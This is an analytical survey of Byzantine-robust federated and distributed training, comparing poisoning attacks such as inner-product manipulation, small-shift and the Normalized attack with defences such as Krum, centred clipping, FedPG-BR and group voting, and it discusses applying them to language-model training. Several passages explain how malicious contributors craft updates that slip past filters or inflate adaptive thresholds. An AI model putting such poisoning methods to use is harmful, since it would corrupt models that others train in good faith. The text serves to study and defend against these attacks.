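*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) identifies another weakness in the guarantees for Krum and the median. The theorems limit the distance between the rule's output and the true gradient, but training makes progress only if the two point in broadly the same direction, meaning their inner product is positive. If the true gradient is short, an output can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

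In Xie and colleagues' attack, inner-product manipulation, the malicious contributors send the honest average multiplied by a negative number, −ε. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes both this attack and Baruch and colleagues' attack as sending the honest average plus a multiple of an attack vector. That vector is the honest average with its sign reversed in Xie and colleagues' attack, and the standard deviation with its sign reversed in Baruch and colleagues'.

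The best ε for an attacker depends on the aggregation rule, and a large ε is effective against the median. Xie and colleagues give an example with honest values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and malicious values −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean. They prove that when honest contributors outnumber malicious ones by one, attackers can reverse the median on average if every entry of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest contributors. With 13 honest and 12 malicious contributors, this limit is 0.29σ. The gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, so the condition eventually holds.

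Against Krum, the attack needs a small ε, which places the malicious updates near zero and close to the honest ones. The proof that the attack breaks Krum at ε = 0.1 requires more than 884 honest contributors and nearly as many malicious ones. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a 2019 test on CIFAR10, the attack broke Krum with 11 malicious contributors among 25, and the median with 12 among 25. Both fractions are close to the most that each rule can tolerate, so the test is weaker evidence about how the rules perform when 30% of contributors are malicious.

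Later attackers search for the most damaging update that a particular rule will let through. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats this search as an optimisation problem and tests the resulting attacks against four robust methods. The attacks substantially raised the error rates of models trained on four datasets. The paper also adapted two existing defences, one of which worked only in some cases. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published an attack in 2021 that maximises the distance between the trainer's update under attack and the update it would otherwise make.

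Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) compare the two attacks in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*. The 2019 attack works on each parameter separately, while the 2021 attack considers the update as a whole, but neither controls the direction of the result. They tested both on reinforcement learning in three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and report that rules borrowed from federated learning, including the median and the trimmed mean, remained vulnerable. FedPG-BR withstood both attacks but not a third one that Fang and colleagues designed.

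None of these experiments trained a language model. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks*, an undated article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes tests of a newer defence called Bant, which did best against the small-shift attack on heart recordings. The other tests covered images and a recommender system. To use such an attack on a language-model trainer that accepts only text, a contributor would have to find completions whose gradient has the desired effect.

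### Using earlier rounds to expose a steady bias

Krum and the median use only the current round's updates, which is why small repeated shifts succeed. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that no rule without memory can fully prevent this. Suppose 30% of the updates in every round lean the same way, and the trainer doesn't track who sent which. Three in ten contributors might be malicious, or all of them might be honest and 30% of the data unusual. The best model is different in the two cases, but the updates look the same, so any rule without memory must go wrong in at least one. More rounds don't help, because every round is ambiguous in the same way.

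For strongly convex losses, the remaining error is at least on the order of ασ² divided by the curvature of the loss, however long training lasts. The theorem applies to larger groups than the one in the running example, since it requires at least 23 malicious contributors for 100 rounds.

Tracking identities removes the ambiguity. Unusual data turn up with different honest contributors in different rounds, whereas a malicious account leans the same way every time. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore have each contributor send its momentum, a running average of its own gradients:

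new momentum = (1 − β) × new gradient + β × old momentum

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Independent noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation among honest contributors falls to 0.23σ. With β = 0.99, it falls to 0.07σ. Averaging leaves a constant shift of 0.18σ unchanged, so relative to the honest standard deviation, the shift grows from 0.18 to 0.8 with β = 0.9 and to 2.5 with β = 0.99, where it stands out.

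An adaptive attacker would reduce its shift to fit the narrower spread, which would also reduce the damage. At β = 0.9, 0.18 standard deviations amount to only 0.04σ. In the million-parameter example, the shift would have length 0.04, too short to reverse a gradient of length 0.1. Krum's wider tolerance would still allow a shift of about 0.35, so a trainer using Krum would need a β slightly above 0.99. Such a long average also includes gradients from about a hundred rounds ago, when the model was different. The convergence theorem accounts for this by using small training steps.

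To combine the momentums, Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping. The trainer starts from the previous round's result, v, and measures how far each contributor's momentum m is from it. It shortens any difference longer than a limit τ to length τ, then adds the average of the differences to v:

new v = v + average of (m − v) · min(1, τ/‖m − v‖)

For example, suppose v was (0.9, 1.9), τ is 0.5, and the ten contributors send A to G and three copies of (−10, −20). The honest differences are all shorter than 0.5, so they stay as they are. Each malicious difference shrinks from 24.5 to 0.5, so the three attackers together can move the result by at most 3 × 0.5/10 = 0.15. The new v is (0.90, 1.84), which is 0.19 from the honest average, about the same error as the median had.

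Clipping also keeps honest updates that are unusual. In a test without attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on digits, half of them from one class, a quarter from a second, and so on. Models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy, while centred clipping did not cap accuracy at that level. The researchers warn that gradient noise in language tasks typically has long tails, which the median and Krum also handle badly.

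The proof for centred clipping covers a malicious fraction α of up to 0.1. Each clipping step multiplies one term of the bound by 9.7α, which is 2.9 when three in ten contributors are malicious, so the bound grows instead of shrinking. Even within the proven range the bound is loose, with an unoptimised constant of 4,000. In experiments on CIFAR10, centred clipping with momentum nevertheless performed close to training without attackers when 5 of 25 contributors used the small-shift attack, and it also did well when 11 of 25 used inner-product manipulation.

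The momentum theorem accepts other rules with higher limits, provided that their error shrinks to zero as the malicious fraction does. Under such a rule, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, falls towards zero roughly as

√( σ² (1/n + α) / T )

In the running example, 1/n is 0.1 and α is 0.3, so most of the slowdown comes from the attackers.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss, noise with bounded variance, and honest contributors who all draw from the same data. It allows attackers to see every honest computation, but the same contributors must be malicious throughout. If the malicious contributors can change from round to round, Karimireddy and colleagues' impossibility result applies to every method, including theirs. They suggest registering all participants in advance. Otherwise, an attacker in an open network could abandon an account once its history looks suspicious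 and start again with a clean one.

### How many attackers to expect

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers have been defending against attackers far stronger than real ones. Papers on attacks commonly assume that up to 25% of contributors are malicious. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach that share.

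Even plain averaging did fairly well in their 2021 experiments at the fractions of malicious contributors they consider realistic. When 0.1% of contributors trained on corrupted data, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. With robust rules and 1% of contributors malicious, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The robust rules can also lower accuracy on their own. On CIFAR10 data that differed among 1,000 contributors, Krum reached 46.9% and Bulyan 81.1%, while plain averaging reached 86.6%.

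Still, "highly robust" seems too strong a description of the plain average. When 0.01% of contributors sent crafted updates, accuracy on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, fell from 83.4% to 73.4%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues find that a cheap defence, norm bounding, protects about as well as the elaborate rules. The trainer shortens every update longer than a limit τ and then takes the plain average. A malicious fraction α can then move the average by at most ατ, and can reverse it only if

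(1 − α) · ‖g‖ < α · τ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the average honest update after shortening. At α = 0.001, that length would have to be below about a thousandth of τ. At three attackers in ten, anything below 0.43τ is enough, which is easily the case when noise makes individual honest updates much longer than their average. Norm bounding is therefore a good defence for a phone keyboard and a doubtful one for the running example.

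The argument that only a small fraction of contributors will be malicious assumes that an attacker has to take over other people's devices, which is difficult. Where anyone can register, an attacker only has to open accounts or rent machines. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider projects with up to a hundred contributors, such as banks and hospitals, and judge crafted updates unlikely there because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. An open reinforcement learning run may have equally few contributors but no such contracts. With ten contributors, one hostile account makes up 10% of the total, a hundred times the 0.1% in the CIFAR10 test.

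## FedPG-BR and the attack that defeated it

Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR (Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience) for noisy policy gradients. It was the first federated policy gradient method with a proof that training converges despite Byzantine contributors. The proof holds as long as fewer than half of the contributors are malicious. In 2025, Fang and colleagues defeated the method with 30% of contributors malicious.

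### One round of training

Each round has four steps:

1. The trainer sends the current policy to all n contributors.
2. Each honest contributor generates B rollouts with that policy, computes a gradient from each rollout and sends the average.
3. The trainer filters the updates and averages the ones it keeps. Call this average μ.
4. The trainer generates a few rollouts of its own and uses them, together with μ, to take several small training steps.

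The filter relies on σ, which here means the greatest possible distance between a single rollout's gradient and the true gradient. (In the previous section, σ was the standard deviation of one parameter.) An average of such gradients is also within σ of the true gradient, so any two honest updates are at most 2σ apart. The trainer selects as candidates the updates that have more than half of all the updates, themselves included, within 2σ. It averages the candidates, takes the candidate closest to that average as the centre, and keeps every update within 2σ of the centre. Fan and colleagues call this rule R2.

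Averages over many rollouts usually lie much closer together than 2σ. The trainer therefore starts with a stricter rule, R1, which has the same steps but replaces 2σ with a smaller threshold:

2σ · √(V/B), where V = 2 · ln(2n/δ)

Here δ is the accepted probability that some honest update is too far out to pass R1. If R1 keeps fewer than (1 − α)n updates, it must have dropped an honest one, so the trainer falls back on R2. The trainer therefore has to know α or assume a value for it.

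The ten updates from the earlier example show how the two rules interact. The honest updates A to G average (1, 2), and G is the furthest from that average, at a distance of 0.5. Suppose the trainer sets σ to 0.5. With 16 rollouts per contributor and δ = 0.6, which are typical of Fan and colleagues' smallest task, R1's threshold is 0.66. Updates A to F are candidates and A is the centre, but G is 0.70 away from A, so R1 drops it. This leaves six updates when the trainer expects seven, so it applies R2 with a threshold of 1. R2 keeps all seven honest updates. It drops the three malicious updates at (−10, −20) because they are close only to one another, and the result is exactly (1, 2).

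If three attackers send (0.55, 1.1), the filter accepts their updates. R1 again keeps only six updates. Under R2, each malicious update has six updates within a distance of 1, namely the three malicious ones and B, E and G. The centre moves to E and the trainer keeps all ten. Their average is (0.865, 1.73), so the attackers have shortened the step by 13.5%, a minor loss.

The same attack is serious when the gradient is weaker. The filter uses only the distances between updates, so shifting every update by (−0.9, −1.8) doesn't change its choices. The honest average is then (0.1, 0.2), but the trainer's result is (−0.035, −0.07), which points in the opposite direction.

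### The trainer's own rollouts

The last step borrows a technique called variance reduction. The trainer generates b rollouts with the current policy, where b is much smaller than B, and moves the parameters in the direction

average of [ g(current) − w · g(start) ] + μ

For each rollout, g(current) is the gradient at the current parameters and g(start) is the gradient at the round's starting parameters. The weight w is the rollout's probability under the starting policy divided by its probability under the current one. It corrects for using a rollout generated by the current policy.

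At the first step, the two policies are the same, so the bracket is zero and the trainer moves along μ. After that, the bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the round began. Both gradients come from the same rollouts, so much of their noise cancels. The number of steps is random and averages B/b under the convention in the proof, which is four steps for B = 16 and b = 4.

These rollouts are trustworthy, but they do not correct a poisoned μ. If μ differs from the true gradient by an error e, the expected direction of every step in the round is off by e. The trainer also needs its own copy of the environment. It can easily have one for a simulated robot, but not for the hospitals that motivate the paper, because a central server has no patients on whom to try treatments.

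### Why an accepted update lies within 3σ

Each candidate has more than half of all updates within 2σ of it. Fewer than half of all updates are malicious, so at least one of those neighbours is honest. The honest neighbour is within σ of the true gradient, so the candidate is within 3σ of it. Fan and colleagues then argue that the centre is within σ of the true gradient. The trainer keeps only updates within 2σ of the centre, so every accepted update would be within 3σ of the true gradient.

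The proof of the claim about the centre considers only one arrangement, in which all honest updates are at one point, σ from the truth, and all malicious updates are at another, 3σ away. The centre is then an honest update. But if noise pushes the seven honest updates σ from the truth in seven perpendicular directions, three identical malicious updates 1.4σ from the truth in an eighth perpendicular direction are closer to the average of the ten than any honest update is, so the centre is malicious. If the attackers instead place two updates at 1.15σ and the third at 3.15σ in that eighth direction, the third is accepted even though it is slightly beyond the supposed limit.

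The argument about neighbours still holds and gives a safe limit of 5σ (3σ for the centre plus 2σ for the threshold). Perpendicular noise is common in models with many parameters, although all seven honest updates are unlikely to be at the maximum distance together. The gap could probably be repaired with the 4σ threshold and 7σ limit used in the supervised-learning proof that Fan and colleagues adapted. These numbers would make the theorem's constants larger without changing its form.

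### The theorem and the cost per contributor

The theorem bounds the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds:

(a constant)/(T · B^(1/3)) + 8σ² / ((1 − α)² · n · B) + 96 · α² · σ² · V / ((1 − α)² · B)

The first term shrinks as training continues. The second is sampling noise, which falls with more contributors or more rollouts. The third comes from the attackers and falls only if each contributor generates more rollouts. In a later version of the proof, Fan and colleagues multiply the whole bound by four.

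The theorem assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious and that σ is a valid bound for every rollout of every policy. The trainer must know σ. All contributors must work in identical copies of the environment. The policy's score function and its derivatives must be bounded, as must the variance of the weights w. The settings must also meet certain conditions, including b = 1 and δ ≤ 1/(5nB).

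From this bound, Fan and colleagues derive how many rollouts each contributor needs to bring the squared gradient below ε. With constants dropped, the number is

1/(ε^(5/3) · n^(2/3)) + α^(4/3)/ε^(5/3)

A lone learner needs on the order of 1/ε^(5/3) trajectories with the same method and 1/ε² with the ordinary policy gradient. Each contributor needs on the order of n^(−2/3) + α^(4/3) times as many trajectories as the lone learner using the same method.

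| Contributors | Malicious | Relative cost per contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |

In the running example, each contributor needs 0.42 times as many rollouts as a lone learner. Recruiting more contributors can't bring this ratio below 0.20 while 30% of them are malicious.

These figures make the method look better than it should because they leave out constants of very different sizes. In the theorem, the constant in the attackers' term is 12V times the one in the noise term, and V is at least about 20 for ten contributors if the other conditions hold. With the constants restored, the bound for ten contributors, three of them malicious, is more than ten times the bound for a lone learner. The true value may be far lower than the bound, but the theorem does not prove that an honest party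 gains by joining such a group, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

### The 2021 experiments

Fan and colleagues tested ten contributors, three of them Byzantine, on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and making a two-legged figure run (HalfCheetah). They ran each experiment ten times and tried several attacks:

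- **Random noise:** the attackers send random vectors.
- **Random actions:** they ignore the assigned policy and act at random, which imitates broken hardware.
- **Sign flipping:** they compute an honest gradient and multiply it by −2.5.
- **Small shift:** they use Baruch and colleagues' attack with z = 0.18.
- **Informed attack:** they use their knowledge of the filter to stay just inside its limit.

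For comparison, Fan and colleagues ran two policy gradient methods that average all updates. With three attackers, both did worse than a single contributor training alone. Random actions prevented any learning on each of the three tasks, and sign flipping did the same on the two tasks other than HalfCheetah. With sign flipping, seven honest gradients and three multiplied by −2.5 add up to 7 − 7.5 = −0.5 times the honest gradient, so the average is −0.05 times the honest gradient and the policy moves slowly in the wrong direction.

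FedPG-BR with three attackers learned much faster than a single agent learning alone in every test, and it came close to FedPG-BR with ten honest contributors. The experiments did not include Krum or the median, so they don't show whether a filter designed for reinforcement learning does better than one borrowed from elsewhere.

Fan and colleagues credit variance reduction for the good result against the small shift, but averaging is a simpler explanation. Updates so close to the average would pass the filter, and averaging them with the other accepted updates would then dilute the shift to 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.054 standard deviations.

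In the informed attack, the three attackers average their own gradients to estimate the true one. They estimate σ as half the largest distance between any two of their gradients, and all send a vector shifted by three times that estimate. This slowed learning only slightly. However, the description of the attack doesn't specify the direction of the shift, which an attacker trying to do damage would choose along with its size.

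### Choosing the direction

Earlier optimised attacks are designed to move the trainer's combined update as far as possible, but distance is a poor measure of harm. If the honest result is (1, 2), changing it to (2, 4) moves it by 2.24, but the policy still improves, and may even improve faster. Changing it to (0.2, −0.1) moves it by almost the same distance but makes it perpendicular to the honest result, so the step no longer helps.

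Fang and colleagues' Normalized attack therefore maximises the change in direction. Let a be the combined update without the attack and a′ the one with it. The attackers maximise

‖ a/‖a‖ − a′/‖a′‖ ‖

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. The distance between two normalized vectors is 0 if their directions agree, about 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

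A tiny change to an update can make the trainer drop it, so the attackers cannot solve this with calculus and use trial and error. They start from a/‖a‖ and add λ times a vector whose entries are each 1 or −1, opposite in sign to the matching entry of the average update. They run the trainer's aggregation rule on their own machines, raise λ if the combined direction changes more and lower it if not, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps. Then they search for the best length of the malicious update in the same way. Against a filter, this search favours updates that the trainer would keep over those it would drop.

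By default, the attackers know the aggregation rule and every contributor's update. In a weaker version, they know the rule but see only their own updates, and they estimate *a* by applying the rule to those. They aim to ruin the policy, not to plant a particular behaviour.

In the main tests, 9 of 30 contributors were malicious. Fang and colleagues report the average score over ten attempts by the trained policy:

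| Task and rule | No attack | Normalized attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, FedPG-BR | 500 | 101.4 |
| Cart Pole, FedPG-BR, attackers see only their own updates | 500 | 242.6 |
| Lunar Lander, median | 219.3 | −33.3 |

A Cart Pole policy earns one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. Under attack, the FedPG-BR policy scored about 100. Fang and colleagues also tested random noise, random actions and two older optimised attacks, but only the Normalized attack substantially damaged FedPG-BR on all three of their tasks. (The third was Inverted Pendulum, which is similar to Cart Pole but has continuous actions.) The attack still worked when it began halfway through training. When the researchers added a little random noise to the rewards, so that contributors no longer saw identical environments, FedPG-BR scored below 100.

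The attackers' detailed knowledge matters, since the score more than doubled, to 242.6, when they saw only their own updates. But that is still less than half of the maximum, and a contributor to an open project could plausibly know that much.

### Why the theorem did not prevent this

Nine of the 30 contributors were malicious, well below one half, and in the main Cart Pole test all contributors faced the same task. But the condition on δ clearly fails. For 30 contributors with 16 rollouts each, the theorem requires δ to be at most 1/2,400. Both teams set it to 0.6, so R1 is guaranteed to cover all the honest updates only 40% of the time.

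The fallback to R2 does not fully make up for this, because the trainer uses it only when fewer than 21 updates survive R1, and it cannot tell which of the survivors are honest. If nine malicious and twelve honest updates survive, the count reaches 21 and the trainer continues without the other nine honest updates.

A smaller δ would not have been enough, because the theorem also requires 2n/δ to be at most e^(B/2). With 30 contributors, both conditions can hold only if each contributor generates at least 25 rollouts per round.

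Even then, the bound would be too loose to rule out the attack. Cart Pole rewards are never negative, and Fang and colleagues used no baseline. Since the score function averages to zero, some possible rollouts must have gradients with no positive component along the true gradient. Those gradients differ from the true gradient by at least its length, ‖∇J‖, so σ must be at least ‖∇J‖. The squared length of the true gradient is therefore already at most σ², and a bound above σ² adds no information. With 30% of 30 contributors malicious, the attackers' term alone stays above σ² until each contributor generates about 540 rollouts per round, or about 2,400 with the extra factor of four, compared with the 16 used in the test.

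The filter can also accept updates that together reverse a step. By Fan and colleagues' own reasoning, with ten contributors, 16 rollouts each and δ = 0.6, R1 can accept an update about 2σ from the true gradient. Three such updates in ten move the average by 0.6σ, which can reverse any gradient shorter than that.

Finally, the theorem bounds the length of the gradient but not the reward, and the gradient is also short when a policy is stuck in a poor local optimum. Fang and colleagues suggest that small deviations, repeated every round, lead the policy to such an optimum. Their result is consistent with the theorem but leaves little reason to rely on the theorem at realistic batch sizes.

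### A threshold that adapts during training

The trainer also has to choose σ. If σ is too small, the filter drops honest contributors, and if it is too large, more malicious updates pass. Fan and colleagues used estimates of 0.06 for Cart Pole, 0.07 for Lunar Lander and 0.9 for HalfCheetah. They kept each estimate fixed for the whole run, although the spread of honest gradients can change as the policy learns.

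Yang, Lyu and Jamalipour (2026), in *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy*, replaced the fixed value with one that the trainer recalculates in every round. Their method, DAPCR-FedPG, is for rival companies that deploy drones to provide communication and computing services. The trainer measures the distance between every pair of updates and sets

ε = mean distance + ω × standard deviation of the distances

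where ω is a chosen weight. It then applies the two rules of FedPG-BR with ε in place of σ.

In a simulation with five companies, two of which added heavy noise to their gradients, the adaptive filter consistently kept three updates, the right number. A filter with a fixed σ sometimes kept three and sometimes accepted all five. The adaptive threshold grew as the honest gradients moved further apart during training. Policies trained with the adaptive filter earned steadier rewards than those trained with a fixed threshold or no filter.

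The noisy companies in this test did not try to exploit the threshold, but attackers could do so by raising ε, which the trainer calculates from all the updates, including malicious ones. Suppose the three honest updates nearly coincide, one attacker sends a decoy 1,000 units away, and its partner sends an update 100 units away in the same direction. The mean of the ten pairwise distances is 420. With about 130 rollouts per company, the strict threshold is then at least 158, whatever values the trainer chooses for δ and for a non-negative ω. The partner's update passes and moves the average of the four nearest updates by 25 units. If the decoy is ten times further away, the partner's update can be too, so two attackers in five can do unlimited damage. A fixed σ avoids this problem, and an adaptive threshold would be safer if the trainer based it on the median distance or on its own rollouts.

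### Separate policies and a vote

Fang and colleagues propose limiting how many policies an attacker can affect. The trainer runs each contributor's ID through a hash, a fixed scrambling function, and uses the result to assign the contributor to a group. Each group trains its own policy with an aggregation rule such as the median or FedPG-BR. To choose an action, the system combines the policies' outputs. If each policy outputs an action from a fixed list, the system takes the most common one. If actions are continuous, such as a force, it takes their geometric median.

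A malicious contributor can corrupt only its own group's policy. In the worst case, it switches one vote from the winning action to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. The action is therefore certain to stay the same if the number of malicious contributors is at most

⌊ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2 ⌋

where the votes are those that the policies would have cast without an attack. The number t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With five groups:

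| Vote without an attack | Malicious contributors tolerated |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 |

Suppose four policies would push the cart left and one would push it right. One attacker can change the vote to 3 to 2, which still sends the cart left, but two attackers in different groups can change it to 2 to 3 and send the cart right.

For continuous actions, the guarantee limits how far an attack can move the chosen action. Let w now be the largest distance between any policy's proposed action and the action chosen without an attack. With M groups and f malicious contributors, where f is less than M/2, the chosen action moves by at most 2w(M − f)/(M − 2f). This limit uses the same lemma as Cao and Lai's MMPG. With five groups, it is about 2.7w for one attacker and 6w for two.

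Protection against the three attackers of the running example cannot be guaranteed with five groups, but it can with seven if they are unanimous. However, if the trainer divides ten contributors among seven groups, most groups have a single member and therefore no honest majority. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, and it means only that the chosen action is the same as it would have been without the attack, even if that action was bad.

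In the experiments, the defence worked against far more malicious contributors than the theorem covers. With five groups, the theorem covers at most two, and covering nine would take 19 unanimous groups. Yet with five groups and 9 of 30 contributors malicious, FedPG-BR scored 500 on Cart Pole under the Normalized attack, the same as without the attack. The trimmed mean scored 1,000 on Inverted Pendulum under random actions, compared with 152.7 when all contributors trained one policy. The defence also held with 40% of contributors malicious.

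The groups' own aggregation rules must account for much of the success, because plain averaging inside the groups remained vulnerable. Random grouping also helps. If the trainer splits 30 contributors into five equal groups, any one group has a 24% chance of being at least half malicious, but the chance that three or more groups are is only about 0.6%. A damaged policy may also choose the right action in most situations, so the vote can correct its mistakes when the other policies make different ones.

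If contributors can choose their own IDs, an attacker might do better than chance by computing the hashes in advance and registering accounts that fall into the groups it wants. A trainer can prevent this by adding a secret number to the hash or by assigning groups at random after registration closes.

A newer attack defeats the combination of FedPG-BR and voting. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes V-BSA, which manipulates behaviour in selected states and leaves routine ones alone. The resulting update has a normal size and stays within an estimated range for each parameter, so it passes the filter. The test used Lunar Lander with five groups and two malicious contributors in each. The total of ten is five times as many as the voting theorem can cover, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show that the good experimental scores depended on the attacks used.

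The defence also requires more computation and storage. Each contributor works for only one group, so its computation per round stays the same, but each policy learns from a fifth as many contributors. By Fan and colleagues' formula for training without attackers, each contributor would then need about 2.9 (5^(2/3)) times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. The system must also store and run five policies instead of one.

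That hardly matters for Cart Pole, where the network has two hidden layers of 16 units. For a language model the size of INTELLECT-2's, it would mean training five models with 32 billion parameters each and running all five to choose every token. The trainer could try to teach a single model to imitate the vote, but the vote's guarantee would not automatically carry over to that model.

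## What later convergence proofs guarantee

FedPG-BR's theorem assumes a trusted trainer and a hard limit on the noise of every rollout. It guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which can also happen with a poor policy. One later method works without a trusted trainer, and in three others the learned policy provably approaches the best one. In all four, if a fixed share of contributors is malicious, adding more contributors helps only up to a point.

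### Training without a trusted server

Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, start with a server-based method that tolerates any malicious fraction below one half. Its proof limits the variance of the gradient estimates, which is a weaker assumption than FedPG-BR's limit on every single rollout. Their main method, DecByzPG, then removes the server. Each contributor keeps its own copy of the policy, and every training step has three parts:

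1. Each contributor computes a gradient from its own rollouts and sends it to all the others.
2. Each combines the gradients it received with a robust rule, such as the geometric median, and updates its copy.
3. All contributors exchange their updated parameters and run several rounds of an agreement procedure.

The third part is necessary because a malicious contributor can send different gradients to different recipients. Without it, the copies held by honest recipients would diverge.

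In each round of agreement, a contributor takes the parameter vectors it received and finds the group of roughly (1 − α)n vectors with the smallest diameter, where diameter is the largest distance between any two members. It then adopts the group's average. Suppose two of ten contributors are malicious, four honest ones hold the value 1.0 for some parameter, and the other four hold 1.2. The attackers send 1.0 to one honest contributor and 1.2 to another, and each of these two averages the eight closest values it can find. The first may average six values of 1.0 and two of 1.2, which gives 1.05, and the second may end up at 1.15. The gap between them is then 0.1, half the original gap of 0.2.

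With three attackers, the same procedure can push honest contributors apart. Suppose three of the seven honest contributors hold 1.00, one holds 1.01 and three hold 1.20. The attackers send 0.82 to a contributor holding 1.00 and send 1.20 to a contributor holding 1.20. The seven closest values then average 0.92 for the first recipient and 1.17 for the second, so the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.25.

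The proof therefore requires a malicious fraction below 1/4, which allows two attackers among ten. The time needed to find the smallest group grows exponentially with the number of contributors. A faster version, in which each contributor averages the vectors closest to its own, requires a fraction below 1/5 and allows only one attacker among ten. The slow version needs 13 contributors to tolerate three attackers, and the faster version needs 16.

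The theorem guarantees a stationary point: most of the honest contributors end with a policy whose gradient has an expected squared length of at most ε². Leaving out constants, the number of rollouts each contributor needs is

α^(3/2)/ε⁴ + √α/(n · ε⁴) + √α/(√n · ε³) + 1/(n · ε³)

A lone learner using the same method needs 1/ε³. With two malicious contributors among ten, the sum is 0.13/ε⁴ + 0.24/ε³, which exceeds 1/ε³ once ε is below about 0.18. The exact threshold depends on the missing constants, but for high enough accuracy the theorem does not show that an honest party benefits from joining.

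The 2024 experiments were more encouraging. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a group of 13 contributors, three of them malicious, learned faster than one contributor training alone and almost as fast as an unattacked group. The attackers acted at random, sent large noise or tried to cancel the honest average. Unlike Fang and colleagues' attackers a year later, they did not search for the most damaging direction.

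Communication would be a serious obstacle for a large model. Ten contributors exchange 90 parameter vectors in every round of agreement. A copy of INTELLECT-2's parameters takes 62 gigabytes, so each round would transfer 5.6 terabytes, and each training step has several rounds.

### From a short gradient to a near-optimal policy

Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, keep the trusted server and prove a stronger result. Their method, Res-NHARPG, tolerates any number of malicious contributors below n/2. In round t, each contributor sends a running estimate of the gradient:

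new estimate = (1 − 1/t) × (old estimate + correction) + (1/t) × new gradient

The correction uses second derivatives to estimate how much the last policy update changed the gradient. The result behaves like an average of all t gradients so far, each adjusted to the current policy, and its noise shrinks roughly as 1/√t. Karimireddy and colleagues' momentum also reduces noise, but it discounts old gradients at a fixed rate, so its noise stops shrinking. With the correction, honest updates keep getting closer together, which narrows the range of malicious updates that can pass as honest.

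The server combines the estimates with a robust rule and takes a step in the resulting direction. The step length shrinks each round on a preset schedule, regardless of the length of the combined estimate. The proof covers any rule whose output is no farther from the honest average than λ times the largest distance between two honest updates. For minimum diameter averaging, which averages the tightest group of n − f updates, λ is 2f/(n − f).

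To come within ε of the best achievable reward, apart from an error discussed below, each contributor needs a number of rollouts on the order of

(1/(nε²)) · (1 + f²/n) = (1/ε²) · (1/n + α²)

A lone learner needs 1/ε² samples, so the factor 1/n + α² is the fraction of that number each contributor needs. The 1/n term falls as contributors join, but α² stays the same if the malicious fraction does. The formula omits a factor of log n in the α² term, which the last column includes.

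| Contributors | Malicious | 1/n + α² | With log n restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.091 | 0.62 |

By the simpler formula, a group with 30% malicious members can never do better than about eleven honest contributors, however large it is. With the logarithm, the bound gets worse as the group grows. The logarithm appears because the proof has to allow for the noisiest honest contributor, who is likely to deviate more in a larger group. The theorem therefore can't show a benefit from recruiting a thousand contributors, but this doesn't mean that recruiting them does harm.

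The choice of aggregation rule causes a larger problem. Minimum diameter averaging has to compare every possible group, which means 120 groups for three attackers among ten but 14 million for nine among thirty. Ganesh and colleagues also call the trimmed mean optimal, and it takes little computation, but its bound multiplies α² by the smaller of the number of parameters and 4(n − f). A neural network has so many parameters that 4(n − f) is the smaller number. It equals 28 with three attackers among ten and 2,800 with 300 among 1,000, so the attackers' term becomes 2.5 and 252 instead of 0.09. The trimmed mean is therefore optimal only if the number of parameters counts as a small constant. Part of this extra factor may come from measuring honest disagreement by its largest distance, since Allouah and colleagues' guarantee for the trimmed mean uses the variance and has no such factor.

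A policy with a small gradient is near-optimal under two assumptions. First, moving the parameters in any direction must noticeably change the policy's action probabilities. Formally, the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix must stay above a positive constant. Second, a weighted sum of the score function's entries must approximate the advantage of each action. Any error in that approximation leaves a gap to the best policy that further training does not close.

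In 2024, Ganesh and colleagues tested six robust rules against random noise, random actions and sign flipping, with ten contributors, three of them malicious. All six rules reached the maximum score on Cart Pole within 1,000 rollouts. On Inverted Pendulum, only minimum diameter averaging reached the maximum under every attack. FedPG-BR had also withstood these three attacks before the Normalized attack defeated it.

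### Estimating from one batch per contributor

A different approach is possible in small, tabular problems, where the states and actions form a finite list and the trainer can keep a separate estimate for every state-action pair. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the trainer's knowledge of which contributor sent which data. Suppose three contributors sent all 300 bad observations in a set of 1,000. If the data were pooled, the bad observations could be anywhere. The trainer can instead average each contributor's batch, which cancels most of the noise in honest data, and then look for contributors whose averages differ from the others.

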